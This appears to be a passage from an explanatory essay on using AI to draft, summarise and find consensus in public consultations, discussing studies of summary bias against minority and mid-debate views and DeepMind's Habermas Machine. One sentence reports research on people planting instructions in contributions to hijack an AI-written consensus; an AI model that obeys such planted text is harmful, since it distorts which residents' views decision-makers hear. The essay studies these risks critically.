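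A good form could help the shopkeeper by asking what will happen to her, how she knows and what she wants the council to do, so that she no longer has to guess what belongs in a comment. A word limit would also restrain the people who write most, who may be campaigners with a model and plenty of time. But the shopkeeper would have to shorten her draft too, and unlike the lawyer, who can choose which sentences to cut, she would have to rely on a model that tends to remove personal detail. Accepting comments only through an online form shuts out other people, including older customers who can send an email with a grandchild's help but give up on a form with six pages and a password.

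Some public bodies ask people to write without AI. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* warns that a model can remove a person's voice and overlook their circumstances, and says the council would rather hear from people in their own words. It also promises to treat all complaints equally, however people have written them. Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust makes a similar request, and adds that AI text may take longer to review and that the trust may ask people to resubmit their complaints. Both are right about what a model can lose, but the shopkeeper's own words aren't in English, and a second attempt is hardest for somebody who needed help with the first. The request is fair to her only if the council will read a comment in her language or let her tell an official what she wants to say.

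The Irish official who worried about accessibility suggested encouraging people to use the web form while keeping the other ways to apply. This would save less staff time than closing the inbox, but people whom neither AI nor the form has helped could still apply.

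## Whose views survive an AI summary

Most of the councillors will probably never read what the shopkeeper writes. They will read a model's few-page summary of 4,000 comments, and a reason left out of it can affect the vote only if somebody raises it at the hearing. Whoever produces the summary therefore influences the decision without arguing for either side. If the summary has two paragraphs on air quality and half a sentence on deliveries, councillors will spend more time on air quality, even if every word they read is true.

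This influence is hard to contest. The shopkeeper could read and answer what the campaign group's chatbot wrote to her, but to object to the summary, she would have to get hold of it and then notice that something was missing.

Councils still have good reason to use models. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how large consultations suffer from information overload, and an official with two weeks to read 4,000 comments will also leave things out.

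### The inclusion ratio

One simple check on a summary is the inclusion ratio, a group's share of the summary divided by its share of the contributions. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 comments (10%) come from disabled residents who object because they need to reach the shops by car. The 500-word summary gives their objection 20 words, or 4%, so their inclusion ratio is 4% ÷ 10% = 0.4. A ratio of 1, meaning space in proportion to their share of the comments, would have given them 50 words.

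A low ratio is a good reason to look at the summary again, but a ratio of 1 isn't always right. If the campaign group's chatbot prompted 300 supporters to write in, their proportional share would be about 37 words, even if they all made the same point and it could be stated in ten. A decisive reason also deserves space however few people give it. The shopkeeper's share, as one commenter in 4,000, would be an eighth of a word, yet she may be the only person to mention that vans have to leave the back lane by eleven and her supplier comes at noon. A ten-word sentence about this would give her a ratio of 80, but it would be worth including because, if she is right, the council may have to change the plan.

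The difficulty comes from using one text to report both how many people hold each view and why. A council could report the numbers in a table and list each distinct reason once, with a note of how many people gave it. The inclusion ratio would then matter less, because readers would not have to infer a view's support from the number of words it gets.

The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Fifty words that wrongly described the disabled residents as nervous about change would still score a perfect 1. Somebody also has to work out which comments belong to the group, and if the council uses a model for that as well, the check may share the summary's mistakes.

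### Three thousand opinions and eighteen models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of AI summaries. The researchers collected written answers from 300 Americans to each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, refugees and tipping. Eighteen models, from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 down to very small open ones, then summarised between 10 and 300 of these answers at a time.

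To judge the summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's actual ratings, at about 0.48, but the correlation for the best general-purpose model was about 0.20. The researchers then used the small model to score each summary against every opinion that had gone into it.

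The 18 models had similar overall scores, between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

The researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries reflected the views of people who said yes less well than those of the others, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, whether or not their writers thought they were unusual. Across all ten questions, the summaries reflected these opinions less well than the rest by 0.036 on average, while the difference for randomly chosen groups of the same size was only 0.001.

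Because the researchers converted the ratings, a gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 of a point on the original five-point scale, and 0.08 to about 0.6. The bias is consistent but modest, and it isn't clear how much of it is unfair. Any short summary will reflect a rare opinion less fully than a common one, and the researchers compared the models only with each other, not with human summarisers. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a policymaker loses little if the summary omits it. The shopkeeper's point about her supplier is just as unusual and matters much more, but the two count equally in a score for how well a summary reflects each opinion.

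### Speaking in the middle of a debate

A summary can also misstate a view or attribute it to the wrong person. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show that common automatic measures of quality barely detect these errors. They invented a short debate about spending money on doughnuts and scored several summaries of it. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62, lower than a summary that swapped two speakers' positions (0.72) and one that left out the third speaker (0.71).

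In their own method, a model reads the finished summary and reconstructs what each speaker said. The researchers then compare each reconstruction with the actual speech. If the model can reconstruct little or nothing for a speaker, the summary has left that person out. If the reconstruction has no basis in the speech, the summary has misrepresented them. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and found 96% of them accurate.

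The researchers applied this to 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006, which five models summarised in several ways. When a model summarised a whole debate at once, how accurately it represented each speaker depended on when they had spoken. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small models Gemma3 and Phi-4 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed by far the weakest effect. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't remove the bias.

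Hierarchical summarisation, which breaks the task into steps, worked better. A model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combines these summaries, either directly or after first merging the material under each heading. The version with this extra step flattened the effect of speaking order in all five models, but GPT-5 and both Claude models represented the earliest speakers somewhat less accurately than before.

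The hierarchical method didn't remove two other biases. Summaries represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the translations had already lost something, since translators often worked through a third language. But their measure compares texts across languages and may be less reliable for the smaller ones. Most models also covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more completely. The difference was mainly in what they omitted, as they didn't attribute more false statements to the other parties. For Phi-4, the political difference became visible only once the hierarchical method had reduced the number of speakers left out.

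Comments in a consultation have no natural order, so the council could summarise the 4,000 comments several times, shuffling them each time, and see which points appear in only some of the summaries. Order may matter less in a consultation. The study of 3,000 opinions found no consistent effect of position in lists of up to 1,000 comments in the two models it tested, although Enríquez and colleagues cite it as having found one. Shuffling is easy, and it would show whether order affects the summaries from the model that the council actually uses.

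### Settling the disagreement before writing

When people disagree, a model that reads everything and writes at once has to decide what the group thinks while it is composing sentences. It may smooth the conflict into a consensus that doesn't exist. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the two jobs. Their system works in three steps:

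1. A model turns each text into a list of judgements, such as "plot: positive" or "pacing: negative".
2. A formula combines the lists into a single set of judgements. It considers every possible set, measures how far each one disagrees with the individual lists, and picks the one with the smallest total disagreement. If several tie, it averages them.
3. A model puts the result into words, without deciding whose view to include.

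They tested this on film reviews, using the short critics' consensus on Rotten Tomatoes as a guide to a good summary. Another model scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The small model LLaMA-3B scored 1.2 for preserving contrasts between reviewers when it had to combine the reviews itself, and 6.4 when it worked from the merged judgements. Merging brought weak models close to strong ones, which is useful for a council that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

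If the formula simply adds up the disagreements and treats each topic separately, it will always side with the majority unless there is a tie. This drawback matters more for a street closure than for film reviews. Suppose ten residents write about deliveries, and seven think the closure will cause no problem while three think it will. A summary judgement of "no problem" contradicts three people and "problem" contradicts seven, so the formula chooses "no problem". The results hint at this effect, since GPT-5 scored 6.7 for preserving contrasts when it fused the reviews directly, but 5.4 when it applied the same fusion step to merged judgements.

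The council could keep the first step and skip the second. It would then have a list of what each resident said about each topic and could report "seven to three", along with the three people's reasons. But somebody would still have to choose the topics. Aghaebe and colleagues could fix seven in advance because film critics nearly always discuss plot, script, performances and the like. If the council's topics are "air quality", "trade" and "safety", the case of the old woman who talks to nobody else all week doesn't fit under any of them.

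### Does a well-written comment count for more?

Sanders and Young worried that human listeners mistake a good style for a good argument. A model that summarises comments could easily make the same mistake, or a different one. Some evidence supports this. In the study of 3,000 opinions, people who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, with phrases like "I'm not sure", and the researchers suggest that models overlooked these opinions because they sounded less confident or less clear. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the wording while keeping the opinion the same.

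No published experiment seems to have done this for consultation summaries, whether by dialect, emotion or quality of writing. The nearest test comes from scientific reviewing, where *Style over Substance?* (2026) examines how models review the same research papers before and after another model has rewritten them. After some kinds of rewriting, the reviewing models were more positive about the presentation, but also about the method, the theory and the contribution, even though the research hadn't changed. Unlike a summariser, a reviewer is supposed to give marks, so the effect on a consultation could be smaller or take a different form.

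People may also try to hijack an AI-written consensus by planting instructions in their contributions. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found that their success depends on the rhetoric they use and on how opinion is divided. The study covers attackers, so it provides little evidence about residents who merely write with feeling.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) uses a suitable design for a related problem. It compares a model's repeated summaries of a person's life story with and without a label giving the person's demographic group. To test style, a council could write the point about the noon delivery in plain, emotional, official and broken English, put one version at a time among the other comments, and count how often the point reaches the summary. If the official version gets through far more often,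 the shopkeeper was right to have a model draft her comment, despite the effect on her voice. That result would also mean that a comment's style affects whether the council hears its point, which it should not.

### The Habermas Machine

Some systems go beyond reporting what people said and look for a statement they could all accept. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 participants.

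Participants in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then wrote candidate statements for the group, for example 32. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, based on that person's opinion. The system used these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. Participants then ranked the top statements themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and received revised statements that took the criticisms into account. A round on one question lasted about 15 minutes.

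The election method compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats each of the others wins. Suppose five residents rank three statements about the street: close it fully (A), close it but admit vans and disabled drivers (B), or leave it as it is (C). Two residents prefer A to B to C, two prefer C to B to A, and one prefers B to A to C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one resident ranks it first. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie between A and C.

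Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's version, where 50% would mean no preference. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight than that. The summary studies found the opposite. The difference is probably because people here could object to a statement they disliked before it was final.

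According to Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the machine's developers, the simulated election did the most to win people's approval. An ordinary model that writes a single statement lacks this step. A fairly small and old model that the team had trained on participants' choices predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose one.

### Agreeing on a sentence

Suppose all five residents approve the statement "The street should stay open to those who need it." The shopkeeper is thinking of vans, a disabled resident of his car, and a young father of his cargo bike. They accept the same wording but differ on who should have access, which they will discover when the council starts issuing permits. If they had talked to each other, somebody would probably have asked what "need" meant.

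Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but doubts the kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that people should organise a discussion around reaching consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable wording may undermine the independence of the people deliberating. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. In the experiments, participants never spoke to one another. Each wrote to the machine and read what it wrote back. A resident who thought a shopkeeper's fears were exaggerated could tell the machine, but the shopkeeper would never hear his reasons or be able to answer them.

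The defenders have a partial answer. Participants often reported learning about other people's views, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their own. Someone who dislikes confrontation may also be franker with a machine than in front of her neighbours. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement could list both what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which would give a later meeting its agenda. They also concede that a fully digital process may do little to build trust and empathy, and that nobody knows whether people would accept and carry out a decision reached without that trust and empathy.

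The objection seems right about what the machine produces, but it is weaker against some of the machine's uses. Five people can accept a statement's wording without understanding each other, so a council shouldn't present the statement as the outcome of a discussion. It could still save the residents an evening as a draft for a discussion they haven't had yet.

### From five people to a thousand

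The experiments used groups of up to five, which a human mediator can easily handle. The hope is to use the system with much larger groups, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge several problems with this. A system that looks for a statement acceptable to thousands may settle on something short and bland. It may also predict some people's preferences less accurately, particularly if they have trouble expressing themselves or don't write standard English, which would favour articulate people. People could exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement in their direction. It is also hard for a person to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes an opinion that nobody holds.

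One proposal is to summarize in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would produce a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where their point had disappeared.

The seating plan would matter a great deal. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents need access by car. If the organisers seat one of them at each table of ten, each could be outvoted nine to one, and their objection might vanish in the first round although a tenth of the residents share it. If they sit together at ten tables instead, their case will appear in ten of the 100 statements. The revised statements in the original experiments favoured minorities, which might protect a lone objector, but nobody has yet shown that this effect would last through three rounds. Tessler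 and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in real settings.

*Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so AI speeds up the mediator's work without saving participants any time. Even a perfect mediator wouldn't change this. A shopkeeper who can't leave the till for a hearing may not have three free evenings for an online discussion either.

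### The case for using AI anyway

Enríquez and colleagues make the most confident recent argument for AI in deliberation, taking these risks into account. Their argument is based on cost. Forums that work well need trained facilitators and become more expensive with each extra participant, whereas a model can prompt one more person to reflect, summarise one more comment or check one more message for abuse at almost no additional cost. They add that the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold each year.

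They can point to some encouraging experiments. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an assistant that suggested politer or more understanding ways to phrase a message. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Their positions on the policy did not shift. The campaign group's chatbot, by contrast, is meant to shift positions.

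Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support citizens and never to replace them, and they draw a useful distinction between discovering a consensus and generating one. The platform Pol.is discovers consensus by having residents submit short statements and vote on one another's. Its software then shows which statements have support across groups that otherwise disagree. A resident might write "let vans in until noon", for example, and both traders and cyclists might vote for it. The Habermas Machine instead generates a consensus by having a model write the statement that people then approve. Discovery is easier to trust because anybody can trace the result, but Tessler and colleagues object that brief statements and votes miss much of the reasoning behind them. The shopkeeper could vote for the statement about vans, but her reason for caring about noon might never appear.

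Enríquez and colleagues' strongest point is that people who reject AI summaries often compare them with an official who reads everything carefully and fairly, and a council with 4,000 comments may not have one. The summary studies don't show how well a tired official would have done. Still, this doesn't justify trusting a summary that nobody has checked. Enríquez and colleagues accept that models under-represent minority views, and they describe the existing evidence as showing that the parts can work in carefully designed settings. That is far from showing that they work reliably elsewhere.

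The 18 models differed so little that how a council uses the model may matter more than which one it buys. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes from the critics' arguments that people's approval of a text is too weak a test, and that they must also be able to trace, dispute and change how it represents them. In the summary of comments on the street, each point could link to the comments behind it, and an official could read every comment that no point links to. This would take far less time than reading all 4,000, and it would catch the comments most likely to have been left out. The council could also send each contributor the passage meant to cover her comment, in the language she used when she first explained the problem, and allow a week for corrections before the councillors see anything. The shopkeeper could then reply that "concerns about loading" isn't quite right,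 and add that the van comes at noon.
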